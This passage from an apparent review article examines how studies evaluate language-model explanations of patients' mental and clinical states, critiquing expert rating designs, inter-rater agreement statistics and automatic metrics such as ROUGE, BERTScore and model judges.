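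average for all patients = (256 × 4.3 + 134 × m) / 390

where m is the average correctness score for the wrong predictions. If m were 2.5, the overall average would fall from 4.3 to 3.7. If m were also 4.3, the average would not change, but the result would be worrying for another reason, because it would mean that the doctors' scores could not help anyone to tell a right prediction from a wrong one. Some overlap is to be expected, since a rationale can be medically sound even though the patient does not recover.

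Park and colleagues acknowledge that the selection probably inflated the scores. But scoring 256 texts on five scales already required 3,840 judgements from three doctors, and it is reasonable to ask first whether a model's correct answers come with good reasons. The three doctors, all at one hospital, thought they mostly did. However, a doctor using the system could not know in advance which predictions were correct.

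The study also had no bogus-report control, in which the doctors would have rated rationales written for other patients.

### Showing the raters the answer

Raters may judge an explanation more favorably if they already know that its conclusion is right. Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, asked eight speech-language pathologists to rate ten explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each explanation was about one person's description of the "Cookie Theft" picture, a drawing of a kitchen scene that clinicians use to test language. The model scored a transcript of the description for seven kinds of difficulty, such as unclear use of "he" and "she", and supported each score with quotations.

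The pathologists saw the transcript, the diagnosis and the person's score on a 30-point test of cognitive function. They then rated how much they agreed with the model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 3.99.

A reader who knows that a speaker has Alzheimer's disease will probably find a paragraph about muddled pronouns convincing, even if healthy speakers muddle them almost as often. Knowing that a speaker is healthy could lower the score a rater gives to an explanation that describes severe problems. The study had no group of raters who weren't told the diagnosis, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown. Average agreement was 4.29 for the four healthy speakers and 3.80 for the six with probable Alzheimer's disease. The lowest, 3.25, was for a patient who scored 22 out of 30 on the cognitive test. Patients with relatively mild impairment are among those a screening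 tool would help most.

The diagnosis and test result helped the pathologists judge the model's severity scores, which would be hard to do from one short transcript alone. A single rating of agreement can't show which of the seven scores a pathologist rejected, but the team also asked for reasons, which are more informative than the average rating. Some pathologists objected that the model treated informal forms such as "outta" and "hafta" as signs of impairment. Others pointed out that it gave people worse scores for not mentioning what the characters were thinking, although the task instructions only ask people to say what they see. Developers could correct both mistakes, and noticing them doesn't require knowing the diagnosis.

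Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, also showed raters the correct answer, but included cases the model got wrong. Their study concerns physical illness. Language models predicted whether hospital patients would die during their stay or return within 30 days of discharge. Five clinicians in internal and critical care medicine saw the patient's data, the model's reasoning and prediction, and the outcome, then rated the reasoning from 1 to 5.

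| Prediction and source | Accuracy and safety | Reasoning and completeness | Clarity and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, from measurements in the record | 3.41 | 4.14 | 4.03 |
| Readmission, from measurements in the record | 3.60 | 4.30 | 4.05 |
| Death, from the discharge summary | 4.30 | 4.60 | 4.65 |
| Readmission, from the discharge summary | 2.80 | 3.93 | 3.13 |

Accuracy and safety received the lowest score in every row, so rating only clarity and usefulness would have made the results look better. The best scores came from a task in which the model identified a patient's outcome from the discharge summary. Doctors write this summary after the patient has died or left, so the model was not really forecasting. It only had to recognise the outcome from the text, although the researchers had removed explicit mentions of it.

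Of the 100 predictions, 39 were right, 60 were false alarms and one missed a patient who was at risk. The clinicians marked claims that were absent from the record or contradicted it in 28% of the false alarms and none of the correct predictions.

The models may have invented facts more often when they were wrong, which would explain this difference. Or the clinicians may have searched harder for faults when they knew that a patient had survived, and let doubtful statements pass when the prediction had come true. Hindsight cannot explain all of it, because citing an illness that isn't in the record is an error whatever happened to the patient. The figures therefore show that the models sometimes justified false alarms with invented facts, but they are weaker evidence that the explanations for correct predictions contained none.

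Knowing the outcome helps clinicians recognise when a reassuring explanation was dangerous. In the one case where the model missed a patient at risk, they marked both flawed reasoning and inappropriate confidence. Zhu, Gao and colleagues conclude that flawed reasoning characterises this type of error, but their 100% rate comes from that one patient.

### Asking experts to write their own explanations

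Experts who write their own explanations before seeing a model's can't be influenced by how well the model's explanation reads. *Natural Language Explanations for Suicide Risk Classification Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper by Stern, Goh and colleagues, used this approach with five PhD students in psychology. The students read Reddit posts, judged the writer's risk of suicide as none, low, medium or high, and explained why. Four language models did the same.

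The researchers compared the two sets of explanations by counting shared words, which is a poor test of whether they agree in meaning. The students sometimes wrote only sentence fragments, which lowered the models' scores for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

In one sample post, the writer described sadness, loneliness, trouble at school and "some thoughts of suicide". One model's explanation included a history of cutting, which is not in the post. According to another model's explanation, the post contained no explicit mention of suicide. Both models rated the risk as low. Stern and colleagues single out the invented history of cutting as a hallucination, but overlooking a plain statement about suicidal thoughts seems at least as serious.

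A psychology professor on the research team also reviewed some of the explanations. He found that the models gave too little weight to previous suicide attempts and too much to self-harm without suicidal intent. He had written the example explanations that the models received as a guide, so he wasn't an independent judge, but this is less of a concern because he didn't only praise the results.

The students agreed moderately with one another about risk, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) of 0.61. According to the professor, neither the models nor the experts could distinguish "no risk" from "low risk". One student's explanation is therefore a useful comparison for the model's, but not a definitive answer.

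### Students and residents as experts

Researchers rely on trainees because experienced psychiatrists are expensive and busy, while a PhD student can spend weeks on hundreds of texts. Trainees can also competently check whether an explanation mentions something not in the post. They are less suited to judging whether advice would help a patient, particularly if their training is in statistics.

The evidence is mixed on whether trainees, who miss more errors, give higher scores than experienced clinicians. In the study by Park and colleagues, the residents gave an average of 4.6 for consistency, compared with the psychiatrist's 3.4. The residents and the psychiatrist gave the same average for medical correctness, and the residents gave a lower one for helpfulness (4.1 compared with 4.5). Because the study had only one psychiatrist, these differences could reflect experience or that psychiatrist's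 scoring habits.

Descriptions of raters and results also need checking. The abstract of the remission study mentions "three psychiatrists", although two were residents. Yang, Ji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT can produce "human-level explanations", but their annotators scored no human-written explanations. Instead, the scale defined a score of 3 as approaching human performance. The narrower finding is that PhD students scored ChatGPT's explanations near the top of the scale when its label was right.

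### Averages that hide disagreement

A high average can hide disagreement between raters. In the remission study, the consistency score of 4.2 is the average of three raters' scores of 3.4, 4.3 and 4.9. Park and colleagues report each rater's average, so readers can see the disagreement, but they don't report a coefficient of agreement.

Reporting figures for each rater separately can also expose errors. The published standard deviation of Resident 1's scores for human likeness is 2.6, but on a scale from 1 to 5 it can hardly exceed 2. A single 4 typed as 44 would produce a standard deviation of about 2.6 and raise the resident's average by almost 0.2.

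Some measures of agreement are easy to satisfy. Yang, Ji and colleagues report that the annotators agreed on 96.6% of ChatGPT's scores, but this figure includes any score that at least two of the three annotators gave. Three people choosing at random from four scores would agree by this measure 62.5% of the time, and they would always agree if they used only two of the four scores.

Agreement looks weaker when measured by Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters. For ChatGPT's explanations, it was 0.94 for fluency, 0.53 for reliability, 0.39 for completeness and 0.36 for the overall score. For the wrong predictions alone, the kappa for reliability fell to 0.34. The annotators agreed much more about how ChatGPT's text read than about whether its content was sound. For InstructGPT-3, whose explanations were mostly poor, kappa was 0.55 for fluency and about 0.6 for the other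 scores.

For the dementia study, Xu, Kadambi and colleagues report an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.63, which they describe as moderate. The averages and standard deviations that they publish for the ten cases allow a rough check. Differences between the cases contribute a variance of about 0.121, and differences between raters of the same case contribute about 0.736:

ICC for one rater = 0.121 / (0.121 + 0.736) ≈ 0.14

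ICC for the average of eight raters = 0.121 / (0.121 + 0.736 / 8) ≈ 0.57

The published figure is close to the second result, so it almost certainly describes the average of all eight pathologists. Averaging cancels out much of the disagreement, so it is a sensible way to find out which explanations are better overall. But a patient usually sees one clinician, and the first result suggests that one pathologist's rating poorly predicts another's. That result is low partly because the ten explanations received similar scores, which lowers the ICC.

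*ClinicRealm* reports Fleiss' kappa values from 0.26 to 0.79, but these are hard to interpret. Five clinicians each rated 20 cases, which gives an average of only one rating for each of the 100 cases, and kappa requires at least two. The values must come from cases that more than one clinician happened to rate, or from ratings outside the scheme that the paper describes.

### Is the disagreement noise?

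Agreement was lowest among psychiatrists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 language model replies to messages about mental health. The replies were not explanations of anyone's psychological state. The psychiatrists had similar training, the same instructions and a calibrated rubric covering eight factors, but their intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm and highest on ADHD.

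The researchers then interviewed the psychiatrists and concluded that they disagreed because each had a different but coherent clinical philosophy, not because of measurement error. On suicide, they probably differed in how much risk they would tolerate and how directive they thought a model should be. If so, developers who train a model on the average rating are discarding a real difference of opinion. For example, if one psychiatrist rates a reply 5 because it firmly tells the user to seek help, and another rates it 1 for the same reason, the average of 3 represents neither view.

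The pattern across topics supports this interpretation, because careless rating should affect scores for ADHD and suicide about equally, whereas differences in clinical philosophy should matter most where the stakes are highest. The interviews are weaker evidence, because people can construct a principled reason for a score after giving it, much as a language model can for a label. Having the psychiatrists rate the same replies again some weeks later would provide stronger evidence. If each repeated their own scores and still disagreed with the others, the differences would be stable, but if their own scores changed as much as they differed from one another's, much of the disagreement would be noise.

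Raters may also understand the question differently. In the remission study, the psychiatrist's scores for consistency averaged about 3.4 and Resident 2's about 4.9, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.4. They probably had different ideas of what a 5 required. Random slips would not produce such a steady gap, and a difference in clinical philosophy is unlikely to explain it, because the question was only whether the text matched the prediction. Some of the speech-language pathologists' comments also suggested that the definitions of certain difficulties were unclear.

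How to treat disagreement between raters depends on the claim they are rating. If two raters disagree about whether the grieving man's eyes are dry, one of them is wrong, and the footage will show which. If they disagree about whether he needs a referral so soon after his brother's death, both may be competent clinicians who weigh the risks of treatment and delay differently. Even this disagreement is partly about facts. A psychiatrist who believes that firm instructions protect suicidal people and one who believes that they drive people away can both be right only if they have different patients in mind. Finding out which view is right requires evidence about what happens to patients, because more ratings would only show how many psychiatrists hold each view.

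## Automatic scores for explanation quality

Expert ratings take a long time to collect. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) needed roughly 80 to 170 hours of experts' time to rate ten replies to each of 1,000 messages. A developer who changes a system every week can't repeat that after each change, so many teams also use scores that a computer can calculate.

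Most of these scores compare the explanation with something else, such as a reference explanation, a passage an expert highlighted, an emotion label or the input itself. The score is unreliable if what the explanation is compared with is inaccurate. For example, if a clinician has written "the patient shows no sign of suicidal intent" about a patient who is hiding a suicide plan, an explanation that repeats the sentence will get a perfect score even though it is false.

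### Shared words

BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words two texts share. Researchers devised BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps:

precision = length of the shared sequence / words in the explanation

recall = length of the shared sequence / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

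Suppose the clinician's eight-word sentence is the correct reference, and a system writes "The patient shows sign of suicidal intent". All seven of the system's words appear in the reference in the same order, so precision is 7/7, recall is 7/8, and F1 is 0.93, even though the two sentences have opposite meanings.

BLEU calculates the share of an explanation's words that appear in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and averages the results. It also lowers the score if the explanation is shorter than the reference.

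| System's sentence | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The patient shows sign of suicidal intent | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Patient shows no sign of suicidal intent | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| There is no indication that she wants to end her life | 0.11 | 0 |

Leaving out "no" reverses the sentence's meaning but lowers ROUGE-L exactly as much as leaving out "the". BLEU falls further than ROUGE-L because the gap breaks up runs of matching words, but it would fall just as far if the missing word didn't affect the meaning. Both scores rank the correct paraphrase last.

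### Similar meaning

BERTScore handles paraphrase better. It uses a language model to convert each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. It then matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, once for the explanation's words (precision) and once for the reference's (recall). "End her life" can therefore raise the score because it resembles "suicidal intent". But in the reversed sentence, seven of the reference's eight words still have a near-identical match, so the missing "no" will probably lower the score only a little.

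BARTScore uses the language model BART to calculate how probable one text is, given the other:

BARTScore = (1 / number of words) × Σ log P(next word | the other text and the words so far)

The result is negative, and values closer to zero are better. A reversal lowers the score by making at least one word improbable, but in a 100-word paragraph the other 99 words dilute the effect.

In *NeuroNarrator*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that BERTScore varied little across six datasets even though accuracy varied widely. Their system, also called NeuroNarrator, describes ten-second segments of EEG. To measure accuracy, they extracted the event or condition named in each description and compared it with the dataset's label. Balanced accuracy ranged from 19.2% for types of brain event to 75.0% for stages of sleep. BERTScore tended to be higher where the labels were more accurate, but it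 ranged only from 0.718 to 0.755, a smaller range than the standard deviation between descriptions within any one dataset. A developer who saw only an average of 0.72 would have little reason to suspect that most of the labels were wrong.

In 2023, Yang and colleagues also compared such scores with their annotators' ratings of ChatGPT's explanations. They seem to have calculated the scores by comparing each explanation with the post itself, since they interpret ROUGE as a measure of how much of the post the explanation covers. The table gives the correlations for the 121 posts ChatGPT labelled correctly and the 42 it labelled wrongly.

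| Score | Reliability, right label | Reliability, wrong label | Completeness, right label | Completeness, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared single words) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| BERTScore, using a model trained on mental health posts | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| BARTScore | 0.40 | −0.11 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

BARTScore did best when the label was correct, with correlations of 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for reliability. When the label was wrong, it predicted neither. The group of wrong labels is small, so the true correlation with reliability could be anywhere from about −0.40 to 0.20. That whole range is still below the likely range for correct labels (0.24 to 0.54), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

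Completeness was easier for automatic scores to track, probably because an explanation that mentions more of the post shares more words with it. The human ratings also explain some of the weak results, since annotators often disagreed about reliability. But they rated explanations for wrong labels as far less reliable than explanations for right ones, while a standard version of BERTScore gave the two groups almost the same average (0.825 for wrong labels and 0.834 for right ones).

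### Entailment

An entailment check uses a model to estimate whether one passage implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Given the clinician's sentence and the reversed one, a good entailment model should return "contradicts", however many words they share. Of the methods that compare two texts directly, this one is best suited to catching the reversal.

Evaluators can also use the input as the first passage, to test whether the explanation is grounded in it. Claims that the input neither strictly implies nor contradicts are then hard to score. Suppose someone posts "I haven't left my bed since Tuesday," and the explanation says that the writer has low energy and that the writer's marriage is ending. Low energy is a reasonable inference and the ending marriage is an invention, but a rule that requires strict implication would reject both claims, and a rule that penalises only contradictions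 would accept both.

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) uses a related check on chatbots' replies. A language model lists the factual statements in a reply, compares them in pairs and rates from 1 to 10 how far they contradict each other. This finds replies that contradict themselves, but it would miss the reversed sentence if nothing else in the text mentioned suicide.

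### Overlap with experts' evidence

Another approach is to score the evidence an explanation cites. Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024), in *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*, trained models to decide whether a post showed a symptom of depression and, if so, to quote the passage that showed it. They used ROUGE-L, BLEU and an F1 score for individual words to compare the quoted passages with those annotators marked. Their best model on a mixture of two datasets scored 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 respectively.

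Two psychologists and a speech therapist then judged 209 of its extracts, the same number as the posts it had correctly flagged. The three experts found 73%, 53% and 77% of the extracts relevant. All three accepted 86 extracts and rejected 25. Pairs of experts agreed 69% of the time on average, but given how often each said "relevant", they would have agreed about 55% of the time by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.3.

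The overlap scores and the experts' verdicts are both averages, so they don't show whether the experts accepted the extracts with high overlap. In one rejected extract, the writer described being unable to avoid thoughts about someone's death. The extract was on the topic of suicide, but the experts decided it gave no information about whether the writer had that symptom.

Good evidence can also get a low overlap score. In one of the datasets, posts averaged 515 tokens (words or word fragments), and annotators had usually marked a single passage of about 13 tokens. A model that quotes a different sentence gets no credit, even if that sentence is equally good evidence. This may partly explain why the same type of model scored 0.47 for individual words when Bao and colleagues trained and tested it on that dataset, but only 0.10 when they trained it on the other one. GPT-3.5 also had low overlap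 on the mixed data (a ROUGE-L of 0.28), although it identified relevant posts well. Its extracts may have been better than this score suggests, but the experts did not rate them.

Quoting makes it harder for a model to invent evidence, but a badly cut quotation can still mislead. If the marked passage is "no sign of suicidal intent" and the model extracts "sign of suicidal intent", the extract reverses the meaning but still has a ROUGE-L score of 0.89 out of 1.

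To score an explanation of a video, researchers can count how many of the emotional clues noted by annotators it mentions, as Han and colleagues did. Suppose annotators noted that a man wiped his eyes and lowered his voice. An explanation that mentions both clues but invents a third, that his hands were trembling, would still get a perfect score. Evaluators therefore also need to count invented clues.

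### Distance between emotions

Ordinary label scores treat all mistakes as equally bad, so calling joy "contentment" costs as much as calling it "disgust". Jafari, Lefever and Hoste (2026), in *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models*, give partial credit for near misses. They represent each of seven emotions by three numbers taken from a model of how positive or negative words are. The cost of confusing two emotions is

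cost = 1 − cosine similarity between the two sets of numbers

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The published formula averages these costs, but the reported scores rise as models improve, so they are presumably 1 minus the average cost.

The table shows how well two of the five tested models recognised the emotion in 277 transcripts of YouTube monologues. Macro F1 counts near misses as errors. The next column scores errors using penalties that a researcher set by hand.

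| Model | Macro F1 | Costs set by hand | Calculated costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

A model with a macro F1 of 0.29 gets a score of 0.79, which looks respectable, and the gap between the two models shrinks from 20 points to 7. These scores help show whether a system's errors are mild, but they need to appear beside the ordinary scores.

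Jafari and colleagues validated the calculated costs by showing that they produce nearly the same results as the handmade ones, with correlations of 0.97 to 1.00. Judging by the p-values, each correlation rests on only five pairs of numbers, one per model. The comparison also doesn't show that either set of costs matches people's views of which mistakes matter. For instance, sadness and fear are both unpleasant, but a clinician might respond to them very differently.

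The team also had the models write texts expressing particular emotions, then asked people which emotion they perceived in each text. Across the five models, skill at recognising emotions correlated at only about 0.70 with skill at conveying them. Five models are too few to establish much, but the result is a reason not to judge a system's writing by how well it labels emotions. Emotion distance would not detect the reversed sentence about suicide, because it scores only labels and the two sentences don't differ in any of the seven emotions.

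### Model judges with a rubric

A model judge is more flexible. It receives the explanation, a rubric and usually a reference or the source data, and returns a score. The overreach score and the emotion hallucination rate both depend on model judges.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, describe a widely used method called G-Eval. The judge model writes out evaluation steps for a criterion such as coherence, follows them and produces a score. Instead of taking only the most likely score, the software weights each possible score by the probability the judge gives it:

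score = Σ i × P(i)

If the judge model gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.3 to 5, the final score is the weighted average, 4.1. In earlier research, G-Eval's scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with people's. Known biases of judge models include a preference for longer answers and for answers from their own model family.

Their own experiment concerns forecasts of household electricity use, but one result shows a problem that could arise in any field. The judges scored explanations for "accuracy", which the rubric defined as faithfulness to figures showing how much each input had influenced the forecast. Explanations written with two kinds of these figures scored 4.57 and 4.53 out of 5. Those written without any scored 4.49, although there were no such figures to compare them with. The judges may have used other data, but then the score did not measure what its name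 suggests.

A judge that is given the clinician's sentence would probably detect the missing "no" if the rubric has an item on whether the explanation is right about suicidal intent. With a single overall quality scale, it might detect the error and still give a well-written paragraph 4 out of 5.

#### NeuroNarrator's five points

Wang and colleagues use a more specific rubric. GPT-4.1 compares each EEG description with a reference and gives one point each for the clinical event or condition, the brain region with the strongest signal, the dominant frequency band, the main trend over time, and notable changes in other bands. Four of the five points concern signal properties that a computer can calculate, so the rubric is a reasonable test of whether the system describes the recording correctly.

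The score is a weaker test of clinical meaning, because a description that names the wrong disorder can still score 4 out of 5. On a dataset of depressed and healthy people not used in training, the system's labels had a balanced accuracy of 52.9%, against 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues argue that label accuracy understates the system's value because the label is only one part of a much richer description. But the label is likely to be the most important part for someone who reads that their EEG indicates depression.

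Experts also scored 1,500 of the descriptions, and the distribution of their scores closely matched GPT-4.1's. This doesn't show that they agreed on individual descriptions. If the experts gave half of the descriptions a 5 and the other half a 3, and GPT-4.1 did the reverse, the distributions would be identical even though the scores differed by two points on every description. A correlation or kappa computed on the paired scores would measure their agreement. GPT-4.1 had also written the reference descriptions, from measurements and dataset labels, so it might give higher scores to wording like its own.

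The study also reports an average F1 of 0.70 on a rule-based measure of factual agreement with the reference. If precision and recall were equal, this would mean three in ten facts in a description did not match the reference. Wang and colleagues nevertheless take the score as confirmation that the model minimises hallucinations.

#### Four judges and seven attributes

In October 2025, Badawi and colleagues published a much more detailed test of model judges, using replies to people seeking mental health support rather than explanations of their psychological states. Three experts with psychiatric training rated replies to 1,000 messages on seven attributes, each from 1 to 5. Each message had one human reply and nine from language models. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the same replies, except those from their own model family.

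The researchers calculated two versions of the intraclass correlation (ICC), consistency and absolute agreement. Consistency is high if a judge and the experts put the systems in the same order with similar gaps between their scores. Absolute agreement also requires the scores to match. The ranges in the table cover the four judges.

| Attribute | Group | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Judge's average minus experts' |
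|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Cognitive | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | Cognitive | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Relevance | Cognitive | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | Cognitive | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |
| Empathy | Affective | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | Affective | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
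| Understanding | Affective | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |

The judges scored replies higher than the experts did in 26 of the 28 combinations of judge and attribute, and the gap was largest for empathy. GPT-4o gave replies an average of 4.78 for empathy, while the experts gave the same replies 3.96. Constant inflation doesn't affect a comparison between two systems, but it can lead a developer who requires a score of at least 4.5 to release a system that the experts would have scored below that.

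Badawi and colleagues conclude that model judges are reliable for cognitive attributes such as guidance and less so for affective ones. But relevance and safety, which are in the cognitive group, have the lowest consistency of all. The figure for safety may understate the judges' reliability, because the experts gave every model an average between 4.46 and 4.96, and an ICC falls when the things being rated are alike. Similar averages can't fully explain the low consistency, though. The models' averages for relevance and understanding were spread almost equally widely, yet o4-mini's consistency was 0.34 for relevance and 0.87 for understanding.

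Understanding is the attribute closest to an explanation's accuracy, since it concerns how well a reply reflects the user's emotional state. Three of the judges reached a consistency of about 0.8 or more, and Gemini reached 0.36. Even perfect agreement with the experts would not show that a reply was right about the user, because the experts had only the user's message.

These figures are based on averages over up to 1,000 replies from each system, and each judge has only nine averages, so the figures are imprecise. Claude's consistency of 0.91 for empathy has a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. The figures are also a poor guide to how well a judge scores single replies. For informativeness, Claude's absolute agreement was 0.92, but its mean squared error was 0.83, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. A judge this noisy can help to choose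 between systems but shouldn't decide whether a patient sees a particular text.

All four judges are more than a year old, and newer models may do better. Performance also depends on the task. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) found that large models agreed closely with a human annotator on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text promotes illegal activity. Those questions have clearer answers than the question of how empathetic a reply is.

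### Detecting hallucinations and omissions

A score for overall quality can hide a single dangerous error, so Hussain and colleagues looked directly for errors in chatbots' replies. Their examples include a hallucination, where the reply recommends "Anxiolyze-500", a drug that does not exist, and an omission, where the reply suggests that someone with thoughts of self-harm talk to a friend but doesn't mention a crisis line.

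Clinicians, patients, carers and others labelled the replies. Three of them had to agree on each label, and a senior expert resolved disputes. They found 87 hallucinations among 4,418 replies and 124 omissions among 3,368.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to rate each reply for hallucination, it caught 9% of the hallucinations. Experts then helped choose narrower questions, such as whether a named drug or organisation seems invented, how much the reply hedges, and whether its tone is professional. A language model scored each reply on these questions, and a conventional classifier learned from the human labels how to weight the scores. This raised F1 to 0.72 for hallucinations and 0.64 for omissions.

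The narrower questions seem to help. The score for invented names alone reached an F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.48 for the model's general hallucination score. But other results in the same study make the experts' contribution look smaller. A classifier that used only simple text statistics, such as length and the number of hedging words, reached 0.66. Another that used the reply's length and a single probability of hallucination from Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.73, slightly more than the full set of questions. GPT-4o-mini's low score may therefore be due less to missing clinical knowledge than to how the researchers turned its answers into decisions. For omissions, GPT-5 scored 0.70 when the researchers showed it two examples, which beats the combined method.

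The F1 of 0.72 would also be much lower in practice. The published accuracy of 75% is possible only if about half of the test replies contained hallucinations, but the rate in the full dataset was 2%. The published precision and recall imply that the classifier would catch about 59 of the 87 hallucinations in that dataset but also flag nearly 900 sound replies. Only about one in 16 flagged replies would contain a hallucination, and F1 would be about 0.11. GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.15 as a judge of hallucinations in the same study, but on a sample in which hallucinations were rare, so its score is not comparable with 0.72.

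Human annotators also performed modestly, with an average individual F1 of 0.54 against the consensus labels, even after the researchers had removed everyone who scored below 0.2. Licensed mental health providers averaged 0.43 and members of the public 0.67. Hussain and colleagues suggest that personal experience of mental health problems helps people to spot errors, but that would not explain why the general public did best. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only nine providers and 15 members of the public.

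Some of these checks would transfer poorly to explanations of people's states. An invented drug is suspicious in itself, but "his brother has cut off contact" is an ordinary claim, so a detector can identify it as invented only by comparing it with what the man said.

### How the scores compare

None of these scores tests faithfulness, which requires changing the input and running the model again.

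| Score | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses | Validation against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU, ROUGE) | A reference text or the input | Missing content, if the wording is similar | Reversals; correct paraphrases | Weak to moderate: correlations with reliability of about 0.1 to 0.35 in the 2023 study by Yang and colleagues |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore, BARTScore) | A reference text or the input, and a language model | Related content in different words | Small changes that reverse the meaning | Moderate at best; BARTScore failed when the label was wrong |
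| Entailment | A reference text or the input, and an entailment model | Contradictions, including the missing "no" | The difference between a fair inference and an invention | Not tested separately in any of these studies |
| Overlap with marked evidence or clues | Passages or clues marked by experts | Whether the model cites the same evidence as experts | Equally good evidence that nobody marked; misleading cuts | Indirect: experts found 68% of extracts relevant on average, according to Bao and colleagues |
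| Emotion distance | Emotion labels and a cost for each confusion | How far a wrong label is from the right one | Everything in the explanation except the label | Compared with handmade costs, not with people's views of which errors matter |
| Model judge with a rubric | A capable model, a rubric, and a reference or the input | Whatever the rubric specifies, including reversals | Errors the judge shares; faults outside the rubric | Good for ranking systems on guidance and informativeness, poor for safety, inflated for empathy; tested on replies by Badawi and colleagues |
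| Trained error detector | Many texts with labelled errors | Hallucinations and omissions like those in its training data | Plausible inventions; it also raises many false alarms when errors are rare | F1 of 0.72 for hallucinations and 0.64 for omissions on balanced samples of replies |

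## What a sound human evaluation would require

To learn whether an explanation is true of a person, evaluators need more than automatic scores. They need evidence from that person and raters who can weigh it. Take an invented system for people under treatment for depression, who wear a wristband and a simple EEG headset for ten minutes each evening. The system writes:

> Her heart rate stayed above its usual evening level. She is anxious. The cause is an argument with her sister. Her depression is returning. She needs a phone call today.

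### The reader, the decision and the sample

The evaluators first specify who will read the explanation and what that person will use it to decide. Here the reader is the patient's therapist, who decides whether to phone the patient before the next appointment. An app that showed the same paragraph to the patient would need its own study, because a sentence that doesn't worry a therapist might frighten a patient. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) likewise ask for a separate evaluation of each use in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*.

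A sound evaluation would sample one text per patient and include texts whose emotion label was wrong. The 2026 study *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* sets a good example, since neurologists rated explanations for all 327 test samples from two datasets. But only one neurologist rated each sample, so the ratings can't show how much neurologists agree.

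If the label is usually right, a random sample will contain few wrong ones. The evaluators can deliberately pick more of them, but then have to correct for it:

overall error rate = share of right labels × error rate with right labels + share of wrong labels × error rate with wrong labels

Suppose 80% of labels match what patients reported, and 10% of claims are false when the label is right and 35% when it is wrong. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 35% = 15%. A sample with equal numbers of right and wrong labels would give 22.5% unless the results were weighted to reflect the 80/20 split. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) oversampled a rare type of chatbot reply and used that sample to measure agreement between raters, not how common such replies were.

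### Splitting the text into claims

Raters who judge whole explanations may hardly agree with one another. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four clinicians with at least ten years' experience compared pairs of explanations for 50 hospital episodes. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.18 on usefulness for action, 0.04 on reasoning and −0.06 on faithfulness. The researchers attribute this partly to the difficulty of judging free text on several implicit criteria at once.

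Single claims are easier to judge consistently than whole sentences. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked summaries of hospital stays against the patients' records. They agreed on 88.5% of single claims and 84.7% of whole sentences in summaries written by a language model, and on 73.3% of claims and 66.6% of sentences in summaries written by doctors.

Most of that agreement concerned claims that the record plainly supported. When at least one of the three clinicians marked a claim "not supported", agreement was only 34%. If this is an average over pairs of clinicians, it is about what would result if they always split two to one, since only one of the three pairs would then agree. Unanimous rejections seem to have been rare, so evaluators should expect disputes over the claims they most need to catch, and appoint someone to settle them.

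Splitting an explanation into separate claims can also lose meaning. "She is anxious. She argued with her sister" implies that the argument caused the anxiety, though neither sentence states this. Raters should therefore see the original paragraph beside the list of claims, and be able to add implied claims and note important omissions.

Each claim then needs its own criterion.

| Claim | Criterion |
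|---|---|
| Her heart rate stayed above its usual level | A calculation from the recording |
| She is anxious | Her private rating straight after the recording, before anyone shows her the text |
| The cause is an argument with her sister | Her diary, which can show whether and when they argued, but rarely whether this caused the anxiety |
| Her depression is returning | A structured interview within a few days, by a clinician who has not read the text |
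| She needs a phone call today | The judgement of a clinician who speaks to her the next morning without having read the text |

Evaluators check the text's certainty by counting how often statements with the same wording are true across the whole sample. If the system gives reasons for its conclusions, they check those by changing the recording and running the system again. Both checks are needed because a verdict on a single claim can't assess either feature.

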